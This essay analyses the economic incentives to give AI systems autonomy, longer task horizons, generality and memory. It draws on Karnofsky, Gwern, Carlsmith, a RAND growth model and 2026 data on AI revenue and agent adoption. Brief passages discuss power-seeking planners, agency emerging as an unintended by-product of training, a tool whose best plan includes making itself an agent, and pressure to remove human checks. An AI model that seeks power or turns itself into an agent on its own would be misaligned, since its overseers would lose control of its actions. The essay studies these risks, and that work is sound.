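# Economic pressure on the components of AI agency: autonomy, horizon, generality and memory

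## Why tools are expected to become agents, and what agency consists of

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal that someone has set for it. A program that reads a supplier's invoice, enters it in the accounts and pays it is an agent. If the program only suggests how to enter the invoice, and an accountant does the rest, it is a tool. Writers on AI safety have argued over *Tool AI* and *Agent AI* since the early 2010s. Tools are attractive because people take every action themselves. The standard objection is that systems that act are worth more economically than systems that advise, so companies and armies that use agents will outcompete those that don't.

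Agency includes autonomy, horizon, generality and memory. People debating tools and agents have mostly treated these as one property, but a customer might pay a great deal for one and very little for another. Autonomy is how much a system does without a human approving or directing each step. Horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Generality is the range of work it can do, and memory is the information it keeps from one task or session and uses in later ones.

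### Karnofsky's distinction

The best-known version of the distinction comes from a charity review. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent.

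Karnofsky's counter-example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He then generalised the distinction as two short programs, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises that calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results of A and other actions that would score well, whereas the agent executes A.

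Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from the action that follows it, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this. IBM's Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves scoring the options before acting on any of them. If so, even a very capable system could stop after the scoring.

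Critics told Karnofsky that a tool in need of more data would have to go and get it, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool could treat its data, D, as fixed and output a proposal for collecting more, and that its operators could drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown those steps to work as intended. His own account therefore made the distinction between displaying and executing a matter of degree. Critics also said that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun rival teams. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe design, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This left the competitive argument largely unanswered, since he did not dispute that people would build agents.

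Karnofsky later came to agree in part with his critics about the risks of AI. He announced the change in a 2016 blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. One reason was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. This worry was about what developers can easily build rather than what customers want. Another reason was that deep learning made it very hard to see how a system arrives at its answers, and he had counted on that transparency. He still saw some potential in tools.

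### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he first published in 2016 and later revised. He argued that agents would beat tools because customers would pay more for them and because they would be more intelligent.

Gwern's economic argument begins with the point that people ask for advice because they want a result. When we ask for directions, we want "to be at our destination without doing any driving". An investor wants the profit and has little use for an excellent tip that expires in a few microseconds. Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue that a human who has to turn advice into a result is often the slowest step in the process. The human may also become the weakest step. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used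 the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, players were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong thing, and their useful contribution later shrank largely to preparing openings.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual local circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse". That exception deserves more weight than he gives it, because how much worse an agent is depends on the job, and in some jobs the harm from a single bad action outweighs the benefit of a year of good advice.

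The argument about intelligence is that learning and inference involve many choices, and a system that makes them well will beat one that follows a fixed routine. Gwern finds such choices at every level: which parts of an input to concentrate on (the attention mechanism in today's language models), how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design the network, and which experiments to run. The gains can be large. Suppose a program must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which the right label changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from random labelled points, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to place the boundary within a distance ε. If it picks the points itself, it can get a label for the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, and it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For an ε of 0.001, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand.

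Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, reached positions that appeared in none of those games, and became superhuman. A system that learns only from a fixed record of expert work lacks examples of the situations experts avoid. Experts seldom make the worst mistakes, for instance, so the record doesn't show how to recover from them. Gwern concedes that systems that learn from their own actions are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and sometimes need more data.

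Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* makes a different argument from Gwern's, despite the similar title. Armstrong imagined a tool that finds the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. Because the tool is one of those resources, the best plan for almost any goal may include turning it into an agent. Unlike Gwern's economic argument, which requires only customers and rivals, this one is about the plans a very capable planner would produce.

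### Testing the proof that agents can match any tool

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can behave as a tool by taking no action except communication. Let T be the set of policies open to a system that may only communicate, and A the larger set open to an agent. Since A contains T, max V over A ≥ max V over T for any measure V of performance. The agent can do better than the tool where acting helps.

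The inequality correctly shows that an option to act never has negative value for someone who can use it perfectly. But for many tasks, the two sides may be equal. For example, a translator who wants a draft of one paragraph gains nothing from a system that could also email it to the publisher.

However, buyers never choose between the best possible agent and the best possible tool. Gwern himself attaches two conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of learning this to outweigh the losses along the way. A real agent will sometimes act when it should have held back. Suppose a clerk's check on each outgoing payment costs a firm $4 in wages, and a wrong payment costs it $2,000. Dropping the check saves money only if it lets through fewer than one extra wrong payment in 500. At one in 1,000, the firm saves an average of $2 per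 payment, but at one in 100 it loses $16. The proof holds in both cases, so a buyer can't use it to determine whether dropping the check would save money.

The proof also doesn't identify which part of agency supplies the value. A contains every policy that differs from plain communication in any way, so it includes both a system that pays bills and one that runs its own experiments. The argument about intelligence has the same problem. Most of the choices Gwern lists in it fall inside Karnofsky's first step, the calculation. A language model uses attention, and may spend longer on a hard question, while it works out an answer, but it is still a tool if it then displays the answer and stops. AlphaGo learned by playing, but the finished program could show its preferred move to a human player and leave the decision to her. A developer can therefore get much of the gain in intelligence while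 still selling a tool. The developer gives up learning that depends on unapproved action in the outside world, though Karnofsky was willing to allow a fixed list of safe, simple actions, such as queries to a search service.

Claims about which capabilities a task needs also call for caution. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) thinks that planning agents will probably be very useful, but he says the record of arguments that an AI must do a task with the same abilities humans use is "quite poor". For example, the program AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft well, but it remained unclear whether it did the high-level planning that one might have expected the game to require.

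### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objected to the other half of Gwern's case, the claim that agency makes systems more intelligent. A person driving a forklift can outlift a champion weightlifter, but nobody thinks the forklift has aims of its own. Barak proposed seeing large language models the same way. Developers spend nearly all the computation on training the model to predict how text continues, using static data. A comparatively small amount of further training and prompting then turns the model into a chatbot, or into an agent that trades shares.

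His reason is arithmetical. On the assumption that intelligence grows with the computation that goes into a model, a developer needs an enormous number of training steps; he mentions 3.6 trillion. No system could take that many steps if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. So the intelligence has to come from the predictor, which on his estimate accounts for 99.9% of the computation, and tools and agents will specialise more than they compete. (Eric Drexler's case for an economy of specialised services is a separate argument, about generality.)

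Reinforcement learning is no longer just a light layer of training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and later "reasoning" models learn by repeatedly attempting problems in mathematics and programming, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to answers a program can verify. The attempts run on a computer, so rewards come quickly. Barak's 99.9% is therefore a poor guide to how developers train current models, but his broader picture holds up better. This kind of training starts from a pretrained predictor, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from, and Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. A reasoning model that only answers questions is also still a tool, however much trial and error went into training it.

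Barak grants that agents are useful and explicitly does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. If he is right about where the intelligence comes from, a developer who sells a tool has already paid for the most expensive part of an agent and could build the rest at little extra cost, which strengthens the commercial temptation to do so.

### The four components, with one example

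The example of an AI bookkeeping assistant at a small building firm can show what the developer is tempted to add. In its plainest form, the assistant reads one invoice at a time and suggests which account it belongs to, and the office manager makes the entry. The assistant does only bookkeeping and retains nothing from one invoice to the next.

To add autonomy, the firm lets the assistant make the entry and pay the supplier without anyone's approval. The assistant still handles one invoice at a time and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Autonomy can also be partial. The manager might set a checkpoint, a point at which work stops until a human has reviewed it, for every payment above $1,000 and let smaller payments through.

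A longer horizon means that a system can carry through longer tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Suppose the plain assistant is given the month-end close, which involves matching the bank statement to the ledger, listing missing receipts, correcting entries in the wrong accounts and drawing up the figures. A skilled bookkeeper might need two days, so this is a two-day task even if the software finishes in twenty minutes. The assistant can do it without more autonomy by handing over the whole close as a draft, which the manager can approve before any entry reaches the ledger. But horizon and autonomy are not fully separate, because if the manager had to direct every step, she would be the one carrying the task through.

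Generality is the range of tasks the assistant can do. Suppose it also drafts an agreement with a subcontractor, answers a question about parental leave and writes a brochure. Each job is short, the manager approves each one, and nothing carries over to the next.

Memory lets an assistant apply a correction to later work. If the manager tells it in March that this firm books crane hire to site costs, it can book the next crane invoice correctly in April. Without memory, it would repeat the mistake. The developer can add memory with a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, stored notes or a loop in which to keep working. Here the scaffold would save the correction in a file and feed it back to the model with later invoices. The alternative is continual learning, which stores the memory in the model itself by continuing to change its weights (the numbers that training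 adjusts) during use.

Seen this way, Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents concerns only autonomy. Google Maps is narrow, but a tool can also be general, work through a two-day analysis and keep notes on a client for years, as long as a human takes every action. A firm that rejects autonomy can therefore still buy generality, long horizons and memory. And if a new "agent" product introduces longer tasks, memory and the ability to act without approval all at once, strong sales are not enough to tell which of these features customers are paying for.

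### How other authors divide agency

Other divisions of agency serve other purposes. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) drew four dimensions from seven computer science definitions of an agent, so that regulators could fit their oversight to the kind of system. Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, on a scale adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Efficacy is a system's power to affect its surroundings, which depends on how much it can change and whether it works in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly in the physical world. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to goals that a system must break into many subgoals and balance against one another. Generality runs from one speciality to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

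Their ratings of real systems show that these properties can vary independently. They give Waymo's driverless car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use both get a 3 for autonomy, though AlphaGo plays one game and Claude does many kinds of work. The ratings are two authors' judgements, not measurements, but a single scale of agency that ranked all four systems would be hard to defend.

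Goal complexity is the property in this scheme closest to horizon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest task length, measured by the time or effort humans need, as one proxy for goal complexity. The match is loose because a short task can involve awkward trade-offs and a long one can be repetitive. Horizon has the advantage of being measurable in hours. Efficacy has no counterpart among the four components because it depends so heavily on access. The same bookkeeping assistant has little efficacy in a practice ledger and much more once someone connects it to the bank. Such access raises both the value of autonomy and the damage it can do, so it belongs with the question of which actions a system may take without approval.

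Carlsmith developed his concepts for a different purpose, to identify systems that might seek power over humans. He also asks whether developers will have incentives to build such systems. A system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries out those plans. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. AlphaGo plans by this definition, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. A program that only writes a business plan on request is not an agentic planner, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own outputs in pursuit of an objective.

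Carlsmith's definition of an agent does not require any particular opportunity to act, and he says that a system that can only answer questions may count as one. Karnofsky classes such a system as a tool. A developer who withholds autonomy may therefore still build a system that plans.

| Component | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy, levels 0 to 5 | Agentic planning includes executing plans, but freedom from human approval is no condition |
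| Horizon | Goal complexity, with task length as one proxy | No condition; planning may cover a single episode and objectives may be short-term |
| Generality | Generality, levels 0 to 5 | No separate property, though strategic awareness needs a broad model of the world |
| Memory | No dimension; counts towards goal complexity | Absent from both definitions, which do not assume learning during use |
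| No counterpart | Efficacy, levels 0 to 5 | Strategic awareness |

Neither scheme treats memory as a separate component. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that memory raises goal complexity by letting a system carry out a sequence of actions that persists over time, and that the weak memory of many language models severely limits their pursuit of long-term goals. This explains memory's value for the month-end close, but not for the crane invoice. An assistant that remembers how this firm books crane hire is more useful even on a two-minute job where the manager approves every entry, though its goals are no more complex. Treating memory only as an ingredient of longer tasks would leave out this benefit.

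## What makes developers add a component, and how the loss from leaving it out is measured

Developers may add memory or autonomy because customers want it, but they can also end up supplying a component that no customer asked for. Carlsmith gives three reasons why developers might build AI that plans and understands the effects of power: it may be useful, it may be the cheapest to build with available techniques, or it may appear as a by-product of making a system more sophisticated. The same reasons can apply to autonomy, a long horizon, generality or memory.

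### Carlsmith's three sources of incentive

Useful tasks such as selling a profitable product, running an experiment and achieving a military goal involve choosing actions by their likely results, often in an unfamiliar situation that leaves little room for trial and error. Carlsmith expects AI systems that can't do this to be severely restricted in the work they can take on. He extends the point to systems that only give advice, since even predicting an event may go better with a plan for which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

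Carlsmith uses the example of flammable tables to explain how available techniques affect incentives. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only material, or the cheapest, for making them. In his usage, there is then an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay at least as much for tables that resist fire. In AI, the training method corresponds to the wood. Developers lack large sets of examples for many useful tasks, so the most efficient way to automate those tasks may be to train one system that learns new work from very little data. The best way to get such a system may be to train planners with a broad understanding of how the world works and then adjust them for particular jobs. A building firm that only wants a system to process invoices would then get a general one, because a specialized one would cost more to make.

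Components of agency can arise as by-products that the developer didn't intend. A system trained hard enough to predict text may end up planning internally, and its developer may be unable to tell. Separate modules can also interact in ways that amount to agency, although nobody designed them to. Carlsmith thinks unintended planning becomes more likely the more useful planning is, since heavy optimisation tends to find whatever works.

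Developers can probably add some components more easily than others without intending to. Current techniques readily produce generality, because developers train language models on text about nearly everything. Autonomy usually requires a deliberate decision, as when somebody at the building firm connects the assistant to the bank and switches off the approval step.

Of the three sources, Carlsmith gives usefulness the most weight, and he says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that systems with planning and strategic awareness were not uniquely useful. He gives several reasons they might not be. Some tasks, such as translating a text or classifying a protein, seem to need neither property. Specialised systems may do better in much of the economy, as specialised workers do in a factory, and developers who fear the risks may choose other designs. The AI systems of 2021 also mostly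 lacked both properties, which he thought might indicate what the economy would want later. This last reason is much weaker now that large companies are using agents, but the others still stand.

### The cost of withholding a component

Usefulness puts pressure on a developer only if nothing else would do the job nearly as well. The *cost of withholding* a component is therefore the value of the full system minus the value of the best substitute that lacks the component:

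C = V(full system) − V(best substitute without the component)

Here V is the benefit to the user, after subtracting the harm from the system's mistakes but before subtracting the price.

Suppose an assistant that enters and pays invoices without approval is worth $1,000 a month to a building firm. If the office manager has to approve each entry as it arrives, the assistant is worth only $600, because it keeps interrupting her. If she instead approves the whole day's entries in one sitting, with the unusual ones highlighted, it is worth $900. The cost of withholding autonomy is then $100 a month. Comparing the autonomous assistant with no assistant at all would give $1,000, and comparing it with the version that needs approval for each entry as it arrives would give $400. The cost can also be negative if the autonomous version makes enough wrong payments.

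The best substitute may be elaborate. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system could generate plans, a second predict each plan's effect on earnings, a third predict whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divide an accepted plan into tasks. None of these systems has the goal of raising the company's earnings, though together they plan towards it. The company could give one of the steps, such as the legal and ethical review, to a human. Carlsmith sees this as a useful check, but he expects pressure to remove the human as the other parts get faster. He also warns that using a human instead of a machine may make no difference if the human's step doesn't meaningfully constrain the whole system.

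Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, call the demand for AI agents a *derived demand*, the economic term for Gwern's point that people want results rather than advice. They expect people to use agents either to make better decisions than they would alone, or to make decisions of similar or even lower quality with much less effort. For a buyer who mainly wants to save effort, even excellent advice is a poor substitute for an agent.

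Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to take on jobs that people would otherwise never attempt, such as collecting dozens of quotes for a small repair. Without the agent, such a job would go undone, so leaving out a component the agent needs for it loses the job's entire value. Each job's value is probably modest, since otherwise somebody would have paid a person to do it, but there may be a great many such jobs.

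### What the developer gains

Users bear the loss when a developer leaves a component out. The developer's *private gain* from adding it is the extra revenue minus the extra expense. In the bookkeeping example, the firm would pay up to $100 a month more for autonomy. If the developer charges $60 more and spends $25 of that on computing, support and compensation for errors, its private gain is $35, and the firm gains $40, the difference between the most it would pay and the price. The split depends on bargaining and on what else is for sale. Shahidi and colleagues think that the reasons for wanting agents are clear but that how these reasons become a willingness to pay "is less clear", partly because buyers will find it hard to learn when an agent is likely to fail.

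The two quantities can differ widely, as in the example of the flammable tables. Buyers would lose nothing if the carpenter switched to fire-resistant wood, so their cost of withholding flammability is zero or less, but the carpenter would still have to pay for the better wood. Similarly, a developer may keep a component that no user values because removing it is expensive.

*Competitive pressure* is the loss a developer takes by withholding a component that its rivals supply. Suppose a developer sells a building firm a bookkeeping assistant that acts only with approval, for perhaps $300 a month. If a rival sells an autonomous version at the same price, the firm may switch, and the developer would lose the whole subscription even though autonomy is worth only $100 to the firm.

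When a component is left out, society may lose less than the sum of what each user would lose by giving it up alone. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which software has made so easy to submit that many firms report receiving several times more than in earlier years. An applicant who gave up the software alone would fall behind the others, but if every applicant gave it up, nobody would fall behind and employers would have fewer applications to sort through.

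### The RAND model

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2025) estimated what the economy as a whole would lose if AI remained a tool. He compared two deliberately extreme futures. In *Tool World*, narrow, specialised AI systems make human workers and researchers more productive. In *Agent World*, AI works autonomously, does at least as well as people across all domains, and can replicate itself.

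The two economies produce goods and services according to these equations:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI workers, and ω is the number of human workers each can replace. Sytsma varies ω from 1 to 10 and sets α, capital's share of output, at 0.35. If the labour term doubles while capital and technology stay the same, output is therefore multiplied by 2^0.65, an increase of about 57%. The labour term in Tool World can grow only as fast as the human workforce and the technology it uses, while in Agent World it also grows with N.

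The number of AI workers is a multiple of the economy's computing capital:

N = χ × (computing capital)

The multiplier χ is the number of full-time AI workers that one unit of computing can support. Sytsma varies it from 0.00001 to 0.01, so an AI worker needs between 100 and 100,000 units. The economy invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in computing each year, and the price of computing falls by 15% a year, so the same budget buys more AI workers each year. Those workers raise output, and part of the additional output is invested in more computing, a feedback loop that Tool World lacks.

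Sytsma represents self-replication by letting χ rise as computing gets cheaper, starting in a year between 2026 and 2030. In his model, the price of computing falls to about 4% of its 2025 level by 2045. Across his range of assumptions, replication by then multiplies the number of AI workers per unit of computing by between 1.4 and 26.

AI also affects research, which determines how fast A grows. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress requires increasing research effort. In Tool World, AI assistance makes each human researcher count as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each AI researcher counts as 1 to 20 people.

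Sytsma says that many of these numbers are guesses, calling the range for χ "highly speculative" and the ranges for replication "pure speculation". He therefore ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing a different combination of values and starting both worlds from the same economy.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
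| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). The gap usually took 10 to 15 years to appear. The gap depended most on χ, followed by the share of output invested in computing and the productivity of AI researchers.

In different passages, Sytsma's report puts Agent World's GDP in 2045 at three times, about 3.6 times, or nearly four times Tool World's. His table of results gives 3.55, which best supports "about 3.6". Even that figure can mislead, because it averages runs that differ enormously, including some in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer. Two economies that grew for twenty years at the median rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, would differ by a factor of only about 1.7, and a few explosive runs account for much of the remaining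 difference.

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year on average. Sytsma explains that in these runs AI workers were few and not much better than people. Another likely cause is that AI assistance multiplies human researchers' output in Tool World but not in his research equation for Agent World. A real economy with agents could also keep using tools, so these runs are poor evidence that a ban on agents could speed up growth.

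### What the growth gap can and can't be used for

Much of the result follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. He tied growth in Tool World to human population growth and removed that limit from Agent World, so he calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising". He also assumed that AI workers can fully replace human ones. If people and AI complement each other, as several studies of existing systems suggest, the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too, and that growth would probably be much lower.

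Sytsma also assumed that developers have solved the problems of safety and control, and that displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs. He chose these assumptions to estimate the benefits, which a policymaker could then weigh against the risks. His figures are therefore close to an upper bound on what society would lose by keeping AI as a tool, unless AI transforms research more deeply than he allowed for.

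Sytsma also calculated how large the benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. At a discount rate of 8% a year, they would have to equal a one-off total of 2.8 times 2025 GDP for a planner who hardly minds risk, and 1.2 times for one who is very averse to it. The cautious planner's threshold is lower because Agent World's average depends so heavily on a few lucky runs. Discounting also reduces both thresholds, because most of the output gap appears late in the period and a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only about 21 cents today. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. Sytsma considers the threshold through 2045 relatively modest, since preventing a permanent catastrophe could be worth far more.

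The two worlds are hard to use for deciding which component to withhold, mainly because they differ in several respects at once. Agent World adds autonomy, replaces narrow systems with general ones and lets AI replicate. Horizon and memory have no variables of their own, though an AI that can fully replace a human worker presumably needs both. There is no world in which a general AI does long pieces of work and a human approves the result.

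We can use Sytsma's production equation to see how much that missing case might matter. Suppose all AI work needs human approval, each AI worker is as productive as a person, and each person spends all her time approving the work of four AI workers. The labour term would then be four times the human workforce. With the same capital and technology, output would rise by a factor of 4^0.65, or about 2.5. In the long run this economy would still depend on population growth, as Tool World does, but the one-off gain is larger than the factor of 1.7 that separates the two worlds at their median growth rates. The ratio of four is only an illustration, but it shows that a large part of the gap could come from general AI labour that humans still supervise.

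Sytsma considered partial adoption of AI in research. Growth improved only slightly when AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. When they made up at least 90%, it improved far more, though the report is inconsistent about the advantage by 2045, giving it as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year. He suggests that partial integration may capture only a fraction of the benefits. This is weak evidence against keeping humans in charge, because nobody in the model chooses the share of AI researchers. The share stays low when AI workers need a lot of computing or when investment is small. Such runs describe an economy with few or expensive AI workers, not one that has plenty of capable AI but requires a human to approve what it does.

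### Why a gain in GDP is not a firm's incentive

Sytsma's model contains one economy and no competing firms, so it has no profits for a developer to seek. A developer would receive only part of any gain in GDP, because some would go to customers through lower prices and some to the companies that supply chips and electricity. The gains from new ideas would spread even more widely, since in the model better technology makes every worker more productive, including those at the developer's rivals. A company that has to raise money this year also can't rely on a gap that opens ten years from now.

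A firm's incentive can also be larger than the gain to the economy. In the bookkeeping example, the rival that took over the building firm's account gained $300 a month in sales, while the customer became only $100 better off. A developer may also ignore the damage its system does to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Sytsma estimates that starting self-replication a year earlier would be worth about 60% of GDP. No company could collect that sum, so the estimate is an argument that a government might find persuasive.

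### Revenue and adoption in 2026

Developers' sales are a more direct sign of what customers will pay for, and Anthropic's have grown very quickly. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), a report on the company's amended stock-market filing, Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, about 1,200% more than in the same period of 2025. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the company's annualized rate of sales rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later.

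The evidence for OpenAI is less consistent. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), the annualised figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and the company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter. Unless the two figures measure different things, they can't both be right about September. The later figure is safer to use, although it comes from a minor outlet.

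High revenue does not guarantee a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after operating income of $974 million in the second. Its spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year was $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI is on track to use $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. It remains uncertain how much of the value from their sales the two companies can keep.

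The consultancy McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for the most recent large survey of buyers, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said that their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%. Chatbots were still more widespread, with 47% of all respondents saying that their organisations were scaling them across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents.

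The share of respondents who attribute any of their organisation's operating profit to AI has not grown with adoption so far. It was 37%, the same as in 2025, even though 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. The question about profit covers every kind of AI, so the flat share doesn't prove that agents in particular bring in no money. Profits may lag while companies reorganise their work, and companies may pass some of the savings on to customers because of competition. The expense of running AI may also hold profits back, since about a fifth of respondents said it had limited their use of AI.

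These totals confirm that demand for AI is strong and that large companies are buying agents, but we can't use them to rank autonomy, horizon, generality and memory, because the products combine these components. Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can autonomously plan and execute multiple steps of a workflow, so a company that counts as scaling agents has adopted both autonomy and longer tasks. The definition also requires a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, so it includes generality too. Revenue figures mix products even more. In the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's larger customers, those generating at least $100,000 a year, used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications.

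Revenue also depends on how much computing a product uses. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic said in its filing that its agentic products need more computing. A developer that charges by usage may therefore earn far more from a two-hour task than from a short answer, even if the customer would have been almost as satisfied with the answer.

Most importantly, revenue does not show what customers would have done without the component. A company that pays $1 million a year for an agent with memory might have paid $950,000 for the same agent without it, or it might have cancelled the contract. The revenue is the same in both cases, but the loss from leaving out memory is very different. Measuring that loss would require comparing the same system on the same work with one component removed, while letting users find the best workaround. At the building firm, the assistant could pay invoices automatically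 for one month and submit them in daily batches for approval the next. The difference in the manager's hours and in the cost of wrong payments would measure the effect of removing autonomy alone.

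## Autonomy: acting without human approval

Autonomy saves the time that people spend approving a system's work. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up, explains why this saving matters more as AI gets faster. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

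1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, this factor stays below 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a job takes a skilled person 100 minutes, 90 for the work and 10 for checking it, so p is 0.9. AI then takes over the work, but a person still checks it.

| Speed of the AI | Minutes with the check | Minutes without it | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 100 | 90 | 1.1 times |
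| 10 times faster | 19 | 9 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12.1 times |

Dropping the check saves ten minutes in every row, but in the last row those ten minutes are nearly all the time the job takes. As long as the check stays, the job can't become more than ten times faster.

Gwern applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the trading system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its software becomes. He expects the growing gain from removing the human to justify using an AI that is worse in many other ways.

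The law applies to elapsed time, though, and many customers don't mind waiting. If a firm has a queue of jobs, a reviewer can check one while the AI works on the next. She can check 48 jobs in an eight-hour day but could complete only about five by herself, so the firm keeps a tenfold gain even with the check. If it has more than 48 jobs a day for each reviewer, it must hire more reviewers, check less carefully or let some jobs through unchecked.

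Faster AI also doesn't make a check less valuable. In the earlier payments example, a $4 check pays for itself if it stops a wrong $2,000 payment more than once in every 500 checks, however many payments the AI makes. A firm has reason to drop such a check only if delay is expensive, reviewers are too scarce, or the AI's mistakes become rarer.

### How much freedom users give a coding agent

The most detailed evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own customers. It uses two datasets. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions and time each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The second is a sample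 of 998,481 individual actions from the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

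The later decline is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Anthropic suggests that turns became shorter because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. If changes in who uses the product and for what can shorten the longest turns, they may also have lengthened them in the autumn. Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

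Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving each action in advance and instead watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). The interruptions are therefore better evidence that users follow the work than that they catch dangerous actions.

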